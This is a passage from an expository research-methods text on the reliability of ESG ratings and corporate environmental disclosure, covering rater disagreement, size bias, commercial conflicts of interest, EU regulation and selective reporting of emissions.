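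- Sustainable Asset Management (SAM) sent questionnaires to 2,500 of the world's largest companies. About 20 percent replied, and SAM scored roughly another 20 percent from public information.
- Trucost collected the environmental data that companies published, filled the gaps with an economic model, and converted the results into dollars of damage.

KLD could miss conduct that the press didn't report. About half of the companies SAM scored had chosen to take part and described their own conduct. Trucost's modelled figures have the same weakness as the estimated carbon figures described earlier.

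The weights matter as well. Suppose an agency scores two companies from 0 to 100 on three issues:

| | Emissions | Policies | Disclosure | Equal weights | Half the weight on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company G | 30 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Company H | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 65 |

G gets a higher rating than H when the weights are equal, but a lower one when emissions count for half. MSCI, the largest ESG rating agency, resets its weights every year, according to its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*, so a company's rating can change even if its conduct doesn't.

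Companies also respond to the weights that rating agencies give to criteria. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found that companies' reported performance on a criterion improved in the same month that a leading agency increased its weight. Few companies can change how they operate that quickly, and the paper found no evidence that the reported improvements predicted real ones.

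### Harm to the world or risk to investors

MSCI (2026) defines its ESG rating as an opinion on how well a company manages sustainability issues that could cost or earn it money. Many people assume instead that an ESG rating describes a company's effect on the world. MSCI rates each company from AAA to CCC relative to others in its industry, so an oil company can get a high rating for managing its risks better than other oil companies do.

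A score for the harm a company does can differ greatly from a score for the financial risk it faces. Suppose two chemical companies release the same amount of a toxic but legal substance, and only one of them operates in a country that is about to ban it. They do the same harm, but the company facing the ban has more to lose. If the other company voluntarily stopped releasing the substance, its neighbours would benefit greatly, but a rating based on financial risk might barely improve.

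MSCI also publishes a score for controversies, which covers alleged harm to society or the environment. This score is closer to what a study of conduct needs, although it depends on somebody making an allegation. LSEG has redesigned its scores to separate performance, risk and impact. Researchers can increasingly look up what a score is for, because an EU regulation on ESG ratings requires agencies to publish information about their methods, as LSEG does in its *Annex III.1 Disclosure Table* (2026).

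Neither purpose requires the agency to work out a legal baseline. An investor worried about fines or a campaigner worried about a river may have little reason to ask whether a company's emissions are low because its permit is strict or because it chose to keep them low.

### KLD's strengths and concerns

Academic researchers have relied most heavily on KLD's ratings. The data began in 1991 with about 650 American companies and covered around 3,100 a year from 2003 (Carroll, Primo and Richter, 2016, *Using Item Response Theory to Improve Measurement in Strategic Management Research*). For each company, KLD answered more than 80 yes-or-no questions a year, and each "yes" counted as either a strength or a concern.

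The environmental part of KLD's ratings has seven strengths and seven concerns. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) lists and defines them. KLD recorded a concern if a company had recently paid substantial fines, if its legal toxic emissions were among the highest of the companies KLD followed, or if it earned substantial revenue from coal or oil. It recorded a strength for a "notably strong" pollution-prevention programme, and another for publishing a substantive environmental report. The list therefore mixes lawbreaking, legal pollution, line of business and publicity.

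Many studies subtract the number of concerns from the number of strengths to get a single net score, but strengths and concerns are not opposite ends of one scale. *Measurement Of Corporate Social Action* (Mattingly and Berman, 2006) used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that tend to occur together, and concluded that positive and negative social action are distinct and that researchers should not combine them. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, environmental strengths and concerns had a correlation of 0.25, so companies with more strengths also tended to have slightly more concerns. Larger companies had more of both.

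A company with five strengths and five concerns gets a net score of 0, and so does a company with no strengths or concerns. Carroll and colleagues found that over a quarter of all yearly scores were exactly 0. Ford and Saul Centers, which runs about 30 neighbourhood shopping centres, both had that score at some point.

The net score also gives strengths less influence than it appears to, so it mostly reflects concerns. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, it correlated at −0.84 with the number of environmental concerns but only 0.31 with the number of strengths, because concerns vary more.

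Carroll and colleagues propose a replacement based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each KLD item like an exam question and estimates

probability of a "yes" = F(a + b × the company's responsibility)

where F converts any number into a probability, a reflects how common the item is, and b reflects how well it separates responsible companies from irresponsible ones. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.195 with the net score. They also come with margins of error, which were wide in 1991, when about 65 percent of the companies could not be reliably distinguished from the median one.

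This method improves on simple subtraction, but it still places every company on a single scale, despite Mattingly and Berman's evidence against doing so. It may also partly measure company size. Among companies with a net score of 0, Ford had the highest new score and Saul Centers the lowest, and a car maker has many more opportunities to earn strengths than a landlord. Keeping strengths and concerns separate is simpler and probably safer.

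### Testing KLD against pollution records

Chatterji and colleagues compared KLD's environmental ratings with government records. They studied American companies that the EPA regulated and KLD had rated at least once between 1991 and 2003. The working paper reports 588 such companies, although its main pollution regression includes 744. For each company they collected five outcomes: the toxic emissions its plants reported to the TRI (including waste and transfers), the value of its environmental penalties, the number of those penalties, whether it had a major oil or chemical spill, and whether regulators had refused it a hazardous-waste permit or shut down one of its offshore facilities.

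They first tested whether KLD's concerns reflected past conduct, and found that they did so fairly well. At companies of the same size, emissions persistently one standard deviation above average raised the chance of an emissions concern by about 10 percentage points. The chance of a concern about regulatory problems rose by about 12 points. But KLD missed many of the worst companies:

| Worst 3 percent of companies, measured by | Share with the relevant concern |
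|---|---|
| Total emissions | 81% |
| Total penalties | 68% |
| Emissions per dollar of sales | 53% |
| Penalties per dollar of sales | 49% |

Each group contains only 31 to 35 companies, so the percentages are approximate. The figure for emissions per dollar is low partly because KLD defined its emissions concern by the amount a company's plants released, regardless of its sales.

Next they tested whether the ratings predicted what happened afterwards. Companies that pollute heavily one year usually pollute heavily the next, so they ran the analysis both with and without each company's earlier record on the same outcome. These are the differences that went with one additional environmental concern:

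| Outcome | Ignoring the earlier record | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year (average 1.06) | 0.17 more | 0.09 more |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 2.6 points higher | 2.1 points higher |
| Permit refusals and shutdowns | No clear difference | No clear difference |

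According to a footnote, the researchers compared each year's ratings with the same year's emissions, which EPA published two years later. KLD could not have looked up the figures, but the emissions result is not quite a forecast because the emissions were not in the future.

KLD's concern ratings add very little for anyone who already has the pollution data. Past emissions, industry, year and company size together explained 83.1 percent of the variation in emissions, and adding all 14 KLD items raised this to 83.2 percent.

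The strengths did much worse. The total number of strengths was not significantly linked to any of the five outcomes at the 5 percent level. Companies with a strength for environmentally beneficial products had higher emissions, more penalties and more spills than others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with a strength for pollution prevention had somewhat lower emissions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Companies with a strength for well-run plants and equipment had significantly fewer spills, but the summary statistics imply that KLD gave that strength only about four times in the sample.

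Chatterji and colleagues point out that all their outcomes are harms, so they could have missed benefits such as useful green products. This is a fair defence of some KLD strengths, but not of the pollution prevention strength. The published 2009 version reached the same conclusions about strengths and concerns.

These results are a bigger problem for studies of beyond-compliance conduct than for studies of pollution. Concerns mostly identify companies that break the law or pollute heavily. To tell a company that only complies from one that does more, a researcher would have to rely mainly on the strengths, which failed the test.

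KLD's ratings did better on other subjects. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* found that the diversity and governance ratings reflected past performance and predicted future performance, even after accounting for past performance. One likely reason is that outsiders can easily count some of the relevant facts, such as how many women sit on a board. A good result for one category of KLD's ratings is therefore weak evidence that another is accurate.

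### What firms set up and what they emit

Delmas and colleagues studied how five environmental scores from KLD, SAM and Trucost relate to one another, using data on 475 large American companies from 2004 to 2007. They applied principal component analysis, which replaces several correlated variables with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. Two combinations captured almost 80 percent of the variation in the five scores.

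One combination mostly reflects process, meaning what a company has set up to manage its environmental effects. It draws on KLD's strengths and SAM's scores for environmental reporting and efficient use of resources. The other reflects outcomes and draws on KLD's concerns and Trucost's damage estimates.

A good score for process is weak evidence of good outcomes. Companies with better reporting scores did more environmental damage, with a correlation of 0.25 among those that also had full financial data. Much of this is due to size, since large companies report more and pollute more. Adjusting for size, using the correlations that Delmas and colleagues publish, reduces the correlation to about 0.09, so reporting was almost unrelated to damage.

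The choice between process and outcome scores can also determine whether responsibility appears to raise a company's value. Delmas and colleagues measured value with Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A process score one standard deviation higher was associated with a Tobin's q about 6 percent higher, while the outcome score had no significant association with Tobin's q.

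### Larger firms and fuller reports

Large companies can afford staff to write sustainability reports and answer questionnaires. In 2020, Drempetic and colleagues found that scores in ASSET4, a widely used ESG database, rose with a company's size, its resources for providing data, and the amount of data available about it.

Suppose an agency rates companies on ten items and gives a zero for any item a company doesn't disclose. A large company that discloses nine items and averages 60 on them scores 54. A small company that discloses four and averages 80 scores 32. If the agency ignored undisclosed items instead, the small company would score 80 and the large one 60, but the small company may have disclosed only its four best results. Under either rule, the agency doesn't know how the small company performs on the other six items.

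Refinitiv, now part of LSEG, later took over the ASSET4 database and claimed to have minimised the problem. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated the earlier analysis and found that larger companies still scored higher. According to Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, the 2023 study found that the bias had grown since 2019, whether size was measured by employees, assets, market value or revenue.

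Other ratings may not have the same problem. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found that larger companies scored higher at every agency studied, but the link was often not significant within one industry and one agency, though a real link is also harder to detect in these smaller groups. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, KLD's net environmental score was lower for larger companies (its correlation with the logarithm of sales was −0.32), probably because large companies release more pollution in total and attract more press coverage.

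Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, and check whether a result holds after accounting for how much each company discloses. But if large companies really do more, adjusting for size removes some of the conduct the researcher wants to measure.

### Commercial ties

*Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2026) notes that investors pay for most ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings. But some ESG agencies now belong to firms that sell other services to the companies the agencies rate, so they may face a conflict of interest like that of the auditors in Gujarat even when investors pay for the ratings.

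In 2019 Moody's announced that it was buying a majority stake in the ESG agency Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings business of RobecoSAM, the successor to SAM. Both buyers earn fees from companies whose credit they rate. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) examined more than 25,000 ESG ratings from before and after the purchases, using three other agencies for comparison. The ratings of existing Moody's and S&P clients rose afterward by about 17 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a company from the middle of a normal distribution to about the 57th percentile.

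Li, Lou and Zhang found that the inflated ESG ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news. If Moody's and S&P had used the private information they learn about their clients to make the ratings more accurate, the predictions should have improved. The ratings increased more for clients that did more business with the credit agencies, and less for companies with more transparent ESG disclosures.

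A rating agency's ownership also seems to affect its ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied companies that shared a large shareholder with KLD's parent company. When a change in the parent's ownership created such a link, KLD's rating of the company rose, while other agencies' ratings did not. Companies that began with elevated ratings later performed worse. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to unimportant good news that reached KLD through the shared owner. The study covers one agency over a fairly short period, and they do not claim to have settled which mechanism caused the increase.

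Investors who buy ratings have to adjust their portfolios when ratings change, so they can put pressure on an agency even if they have no stake in a particular company. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 working paper by Berg and three co-authors, found that MSCI had kept ratings steady when the underlying data suggested a change. MIT Sloan reports that scores clustered just short of the threshold for a different letter grade, much like the audit readings in Gujarat.

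MSCI (2026) rejects this conclusion and says that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scores. It also published the April 2026 scores of about 9,000 issuers, which show no systematic bunching near the lines. That is reassuring about current ratings, but it doesn't show whether scores bunched in 2014 to 2022, the period the study covered. MSCI says it has since addressed the bunching "where historical patterns occurred". MSCI lets clients see scores from before its committee adjusted them, and researchers with access should use those.

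### Uses that survive

Ratings are most useful when researchers want to know how people react to a company's reputation. In July 2006 KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its stock indices over concerns about its labour and environmental practices in developing countries. The pension fund TIAA-CREF then sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares. For a study of that sale, KLD's change of opinion matters whether or not KLD was right. Similarly, Delmas and colleagues cite evidence that companies' share prices rose when they appeared near the top of *Newsweek*'s green rankings, although investors could already get the data behind the rankings.

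Researchers without direct records can also use KLD's concerns as a rough screen for heavy polluters and frequent violators, but the concerns are too incomplete to show that a company with none has a clean record. Individual items can measure facts that outsiders can check, such as the make-up of a board, and MSCI's rating may suit a study of financial risk. But researchers should not use a net KLD score or an overall ESG rating to rank companies by how far they go beyond the law.

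Following one company over time avoids some of the problems with size, provided that the agency kept its method the same and has not since rewritten its old scores. KLD added its climate concern in 1999, so an oil company's net score could fall that year even if the company did nothing differently. MSCI planned a new ratings model for the first half of 2026 (MSCI, 2025), so researchers should check whether changes in its ratings around then come from the new model. They should also repeat the analysis with another agency's ratings, because agencies often disagree about the same company.

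## Dealing with disagreement between rating agencies

Switching from one agency's ratings to another's can change a study's result. Chatterji, Durand, Levine and Touboul (2016), in *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?*, compared six well-established raters and found surprisingly little agreement. They explained that agencies choose to measure different things and get different results when they measure the same thing. The researchers had only a small part of the data behind each rating, so they could not tell how much each reason contributed.

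The data in *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) include all 709 indicators that six agencies used: KLD, MSCI, Sustainalytics, Refinitiv, Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo Eiris) and S&P Global (formerly RobecoSAM). The paper's main analysis covers the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

### How far the agencies disagree

The correlation between two agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, depending on the pair. The averages were:

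| Rating | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall ESG | 0.54 |
| Environmental | 0.53 |
| Social | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |

If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that two agencies rank a random pair of companies in opposite orders about 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their ratings were unrelated. A company that one agency rates 1.5 standard deviations above average, which puts it in the top tenth, has about a one in six chance of being rated below average by another.

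Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The six agencies scored 0.55, below the minimum of 0.667 that researchers usually want before they draw even tentative conclusions.

KLD and MSCI agreed least with the other agencies. Berg and colleagues used KLD's net score, so some of KLD's disagreement may come from how that score is calculated rather than from KLD's judgements.

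Berg and colleagues calculated from a 1998 study that credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. At that level, two agencies would rank only about 5 percent of pairs of borrowers in opposite order. But credit agencies have an easier job, because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, work from standardised accounts, and can later check who defaulted. ESG agencies have no agreed definition of good performance and no equivalent of a default to check their ratings against.

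### Dividing the gap between two ratings

Two ratings of one company can differ because of measurement, scope or weight. Suppose two agencies score a company from 0 to 10, with each score's weight in brackets:

| | Emissions | Labour | Lobbying | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 (0.5) | 6 (0.5) | not covered | 7.0 |
| Rater B | 5 (0.5) | 6 (0.3) | 2 (0.2) | 4.7 |

The gap is 2.3 points. One way to divide it is to turn A's rating into B's in three steps:

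1. **Measurement.** Replace A's emissions score of 8 with B's score of 5. The rating falls from 7.0 to 5.5, so measurement accounts for 1.5 points.
2. **Weight.** Replace A's weights with B's. B's weights for emissions and labour add up to only 0.8, so scale them up to 0.625 and 0.375. The rating falls to 5.375, a difference of 0.125.
3. **Scope.** Add lobbying, with B's original weights. The rating falls to 4.7, a difference of 0.675.

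The order of the steps affects the split:

| Order | Measurement | Weight | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, weight, scope | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| Weight, measurement, scope | 1.875 | −0.25 | 0.675 |
| Scope, measurement, weight | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The last row gives A's rating a lobbying score of 2 with a weight of 0.2, and splits the remaining 0.8 equally. Measurement is the largest part each time, but its share ranges from 52 to 82 percent. The weight difference is negative in the second row because B's weights favour emissions, where A's score is high, so adopting them first would raise A's rating.

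Berg and colleagues did this for hundreds of companies whose ratings used incompatible sets of indicators. They sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or labour practices, and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then regressed each agency's ratings on its category scores to estimate the weights. With these weights, the category scores explained between 79 percent (for MSCI) and 99 percent (for KLD) of the variation in an agency's ratings.

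For each pair of agencies, they also estimated a single set of shared weights for the categories that both covered. They then calculated:

measurement difference = shared weights × differences in category scores

scope difference = difference between the parts of the ratings that come from categories only one agency covers

weight difference = total difference − measurement difference − scope difference

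This avoids choosing an order, but the result now depends on the shared weights. Each source's contribution is its covariance with the total difference, divided by the variance of that difference. On average, measurement contributed 56 percent of the disagreement, scope 38 percent and weight 6 percent.

MSCI is unusual in a way the average doesn't show. It has "exposure scores" for how much an issue matters to a particular company. No other agency has an equivalent, so Berg and colleagues count these scores as scope, though they note that the scores essentially work as weights. Averaging their figures for the ten pairs without MSCI gives 67 percent measurement, 23 percent scope and 10 percent weight.

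The small contribution of weight is surprising, because the agencies' priorities differ a lot. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. But weights matter little if a company gets similar scores in every category. A company that scores 6 on everything gets a 6 with any set of weights. Changing the weights reversed the ranking of Companies G and H only because their scores varied so much between issues.

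### Do the agencies just measure different things?

A defender of ESG ratings can argue that agencies should disagree, because a rating of financial risk and a rating of harm measure different things. Berg and colleagues accept this argument for differences in scope and weight, and say that a variety of opinions may be desirable. They don't think it applies to differences in measurement, because agencies that rate the same thing should be able to check the same facts.

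Some of the disagreement they attribute to measurement is arguably a difference in scope. Their water category includes Refinitiv's indicators for water use, recycling and discharges, and Sustainalytics' indicators for water intensity and water management programmes. A company can have an excellent programme and still use a great deal of water, so two agencies can disagree even when both report accurately. Delmas and colleagues found much the same when they compared scores for what companies set up with scores for what those companies emit.

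The size of the measurement share depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they note, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. When they used a different list with 26 broader categories, measurement rose to 60 percent. With a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. Only the finding that weight plays a small role held up in every version, so the 56 percent is not a precise estimate of how much the agencies get wrong.

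The defence works less well for simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company has joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary programme for businesses, but the records of the two agencies that tracked this had a correlation of 0.92. For whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, the correlation was only 0.59. If both agencies recorded a yes or no, and each recorded yes for half of the companies, they would have disagreed about one company in five. That is a lot of disagreement about a simple fact, though different dates or definitions might explain some of it.

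Some agencies' scores were negatively correlated. For example, companies that scored well on lobbying with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's ESG. Researchers studying lobbying could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two agencies' scores they used.

Even when agencies agree on a company's rating, they may be agreeing about something other than its conduct. Only Sustainalytics and Refinitiv had a category for air pollution other than greenhouse gases, and its estimated weight was 0.014 in one and zero in the other. Environmental management systems had a weight of about 0.2 at both Sustainalytics and KLD. Two agencies can therefore agree that a company is green largely because they both reward its procedures, which are also the basis for ISO 14001 certification. Environmental fines had an estimated weight of zero at all three agencies that tracked them, so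 these ratings may barely reflect whether a company broke the law.

### The rater effect

Measurement differences also follow a pattern. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others too. This is the rater effect, which psychologists call the halo effect when they find it in job appraisals.

Suppose two agencies score a company on three issues:

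| | Water | Labour | Product safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Agency 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Agency 1 rates the company 3 points higher than Agency 2 on every issue. Random mistakes would probably make its scores higher on some issues and lower on others. The gap could mean that Agency 1 is generous to every company, so a researcher has to check whether it also rates other companies 3 points higher. If it rates a second company 3 points lower than Agency 2 does, the gap reflects its opinion of each company.

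Berg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the categories that all six agencies covered. They tested how much of the variation in category scores they could explain with dummy variables, which give each group of scores its own average:

| Averages included in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Each company | 22% |
| Each company, and each company at each agency | 38% |
| Each company, and each company in each category | 47% |
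| All of the above | 62% |

Knowing which agency rated a company added 16 percentage points in the first comparison (38 minus 22) and 15 in the second (62 minus 47). The second comparison is more demanding because it already allows for a company being good at some things and bad at others.

Part of this increase is probably an artefact, because adding thousands of dummy variables to a regression always explains some extra variation, even if the variables are meaningless. With 924 companies, six agencies and ten shared categories, chance alone would add roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, and the published figures do not appear to adjust for this. After subtracting that amount, the rater effect is still about 9 or 10 points.

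A second test supports the effect. Berg and colleagues used LASSO, a method that picks out the few variables that best predict an outcome, to see how many categories they needed to reproduce each agency's overall rating. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75 percent of the rating, which suggests that the remaining categories mostly repeat the same opinion. KLD and MSCI showed much less of this repetition.

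Neither test identifies the cause of the rater effect. Analysts may specialise in companies instead of issues, so that an analyst who admires a company scores it generously on everything. S&P Global told the researchers that some agencies will not give a company a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question on their questionnaire blank, whatever its actual conduct. A company that ignores most of the questionnaire then gets low scores on most indicators. In that case the rater effect partly measures willingness to report.

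Whatever the cause, a researcher cannot remove the effect by averaging an agency's category scores. If an analyst scores every category a point too high, the average is also a point too high.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, though it seems natural to expect the reverse.

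Suppose a company publishes nothing about safety, and two agencies both give it a 3 by default. Their scores match, but neither agency has any information. The next year the company reports a new training programme and a rise in injuries. One agency gives it a 7 for the programme, and the other gives it a 2 for the injuries. Both agencies now have more information, but their scores differ by 5 points.

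Rating agencies can agree because they know very little about a company. Researchers who drop companies with conflicting ratings to get cleaner data may therefore drop the most open companies and keep the secretive ones.

The finding also complicates the popular remedy of regulating disclosure. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators could help by harmonising what companies disclose, which may well work if every company reports the same injury rate, calculated in the same way. But simply requiring companies to publish more would give agencies more facts to choose from, and they might disagree even more.

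### Using more than one rating

A common response is to average several agencies' ratings. Suppose each of six agencies makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the six has errors of only about 4 points. If the errors of any two agencies have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has errors of about 7.6 points. Agencies do share some errors, since several of them tend to favour large companies that report a lot. (There are also statistical corrections for noisy ratings, but they have trouble with shared errors too.)

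Averaging the agencies' ratings is reasonable for a study of a company's reputation among investors, who see several ratings. It makes less sense for a study of conduct, because the average mixes scores for financial risk with scores for harm and is hard to interpret.

It is usually better to run the analysis separately for each agency and report all the results. If a result appears with only one agency, the category scores can show where it comes from. Berg and colleagues used such scores to trace the gap between the mining company Barrick Gold's Refinitiv and KLD ratings to particular categories.

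Researchers can also use a single category, such as greenhouse gas emissions, to avoid differences in scope and weight, but agencies often disagree more about single categories than about whole companies. The average correlation between agencies was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the overall environmental rating, probably because some errors cancel out when agencies combine categories. Berg and colleagues therefore recommend using raw data that others can verify. For pollution, that means using permits, monitoring records and the TRI.

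### What European law now requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG rating agencies since 2 July 2026. Agencies that operate in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises them. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, agencies already operating there had to apply by 2 November 2026 or stop. Small agencies have a lighter three-year regime.

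Most of the effects are still to come. ESMA has up to 25 working days to check that an application is complete and normally another 90 to decide, so decisions on the last applications may not arrive until about April 2027. ESMA's *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) confirms that other firms may keep distributing the applicants' ratings in the meantime. Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026) announced in July that it had notified ESMA and would apply.

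The regulation mostly requires agencies to explain themselves. They must publish:

- whether a rating covers financial risk, impact on the world, or both
- which topics it covers, and whether these match the topics in the EU's own reporting standards
- the weights of the environmental, social and governance parts, if they combine them into one rating
- their data sources and the limits of their data and methods

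Customers and rated companies get more information, including how an agency estimates missing figures. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes more detailed rules, published in July, on these disclosures and on separating ratings from an agency's other business.

An agency also has to notify a company at least two working days before rating it for the first time, so that the company can point out factual errors. This should catch some mistakes, such as listing the wrong person as board chair. But companies have more reason to report errors that lower their ratings than errors that raise them, so the corrections may push ratings up overall.

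The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A rating agency may not also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. But the ban applies to each legal entity, so a corporate group can still offer ESG ratings and credit ratings through separate companies. Moody's and S&P could therefore keep the kind of commercial ties that Li, Lou and Zhang linked to inflated ratings. However, ESMA can order an agency to deal with conflicts that arise from its ownership, and stop it from issuing ratings if it doesn't.

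Article 28 of the regulation forbids ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. The regulation presents diverse methods as good for customers and competition. It does not require agencies to sort their data into common categories, which Berg and colleagues had suggested, and it lets agencies keep trade secrets.

As a result, the law mainly addresses the smaller sources of disagreement. Publishing weights explains little if weights account for only 6 percent of the disagreement. Publishing a rating's topics and purpose should help much more, since it will show when two agencies set out to measure different things. Agencies will probably still score the same topic differently, except where the difference comes from a factual error that a company catches.

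The regulation also exempts non-profit organisations, academics and journalists who publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. It encourages the non-profits to be as transparent as commercial agencies but does not require it.

Britain is moving more slowly. Agencies can apply for authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority from 24 June 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*) and will need it from 29 June 2028 (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time*).

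### Are ratings converging?

Berg and colleagues repeated their analysis with 2017 data, leaving out KLD, and measurement was again the largest source of disagreement. The three years between the two datasets are too few to establish a trend. Comparing their correlations with those in the 2016 study by Chatterji, Durand, Levine and Touboul wouldn't establish one either, because the two studies used partly different agencies and different companies.

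A fair test would follow the same agencies and companies over time, using the scores as the agencies first published them. Researchers would also have to find out why the scores became more alike. MSCI has owned KLD since 2010, and measurement explained only 17 percent of the disagreement between their ratings, probably because both drew on much the same data. If more agencies merge or buy their data from the same supplier, their ratings could converge without becoming any more accurate. Researchers should also test whether newer ratings better predict spills, injuries or fines. The European Commission must evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029, including whether ratings have become more reliable and whether the ban on interfering with them has helped.

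## Finding the firms and years missing from the data

Every proxy described so far covers only the firms, plants and years that someone recorded. The gaps are rarely random, because firms often choose what to report and when to stop. Some never report, and others report only what makes them look good. Firms, plants and promises can also drop out of the data after a few years.

### Firms that never report

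*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34 percent in the broader Russell 3000. Nearly every S&P 500 company is also in the Russell 3000, so only about a quarter of the other Russell 3000 companies disclosed one. A study of disclosed targets therefore covers most of the largest American companies but misses about three-quarters of the others in the Russell 3000.

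Companies that stay silent may be better or worse than those that report. *Coming Clean* (2011) found that S&P 500 companies with better environmental performance disclosed more about climate change, though it relied on ratings, including KLD's. If that pattern holds generally, leaving out the silent companies makes an industry look cleaner than it is. But in the American registry described below, the companies that reported were the ones whose emissions were rising.

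To find the firms missing from the data, a researcher needs to compare the data with a list that firms can't opt out of, such as a stock index or a register of licences, and count how many of the listed firms are absent. The same check applies to surveys that some AI developers decline to answer.

Mandatory registers have gaps too, because they usually exempt small plants. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied power plants after the EPA began requiring greenhouse gas reports from sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. Plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7 percent, but the reduction disappeared at the firm level. Firms seem to have shifted emissions from their reporting plants to their exempt ones, which the register alone would not show.

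### Reporting only the reductions

Selective reporting means disclosing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones. Some of the best evidence of it comes from a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions that Congress created in 1992. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 companies and other organisations had used it, according to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

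The rules were very loose. A company could choose which gases to report, and whether to cover its whole business or a single project. It could compare its emissions with any year from 1987 to 1990, with an average of those years, or with a hypothetical level. Take an imaginary electricity company that emitted 100, 104, 110 and 106 units in those four years and now emits 108:

| What the company reports | Change |
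|---|---|
| Compared with 1987 | +8 |
| Compared with the four-year average | +3 |
| Compared with 1989 | −2 |
| Compared with the 125 it says it would otherwise have emitted | −17 |
| One project that captures methane | −1 |

The company can report any of the three reductions without breaking the rules.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electricity companies' reported reductions with their actual emissions, which was possible because the companies also had to give a federal regulator detailed data on the fuel they burned. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release on an earlier version of the study, says that actual emissions had increased for 323 of the 550 reports examined (59 percent).

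These figures don't prove that the reported projects were fake. Participants tended to be large companies with growing demand, and joining had no significant effect on their carbon intensity. A company that builds a wind farm while its customers use more power may well emit less than it otherwise would have. Lyon said in the press release that the companies were exploiting lax rules, not lying. The head of the agency that ran the registry told Congress in 1999 that the registry was "primarily designed as a registry for claims of reductions", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on repealing DOE's 1605(b) Regulations*. Those claims shouldn't be used to measure a company's total emissions.

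Where company records aren't available, a researcher can at least compare the reductions companies claim with the industry's total emissions. The environmental group NRDC did this in testimony to the Senate. By 1999, a hundred electricity companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, but the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen 20.3 percent since 1990.

### Disclosing the less harmful pollutants

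A company can also publish accurate totals for its minor pollutants and leave out the major ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, they calculated

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage that those indicators cover

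They illustrate it with a railway company that causes 27 kinds of pollution and discloses 22 of them. Its disclosure rate of 0.81 makes it seem very open. But if those 22 account for only 51 percent of its environmental damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. A positive score means the company's disclosures lean towards its less harmful effects.

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. The way the score is calculated could explain part of this. Suppose a cement maker discloses only its greenhouse gases, which are one of its 20 relevant indicators but cause 90 percent of its damage. It scores 0.05 − 0.90, or −0.85, which counts as extremely candid. Marquis and colleagues acknowledge that such companies get low scores. They compared companies within broad industries, which should reduce the problem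 but may not remove it.

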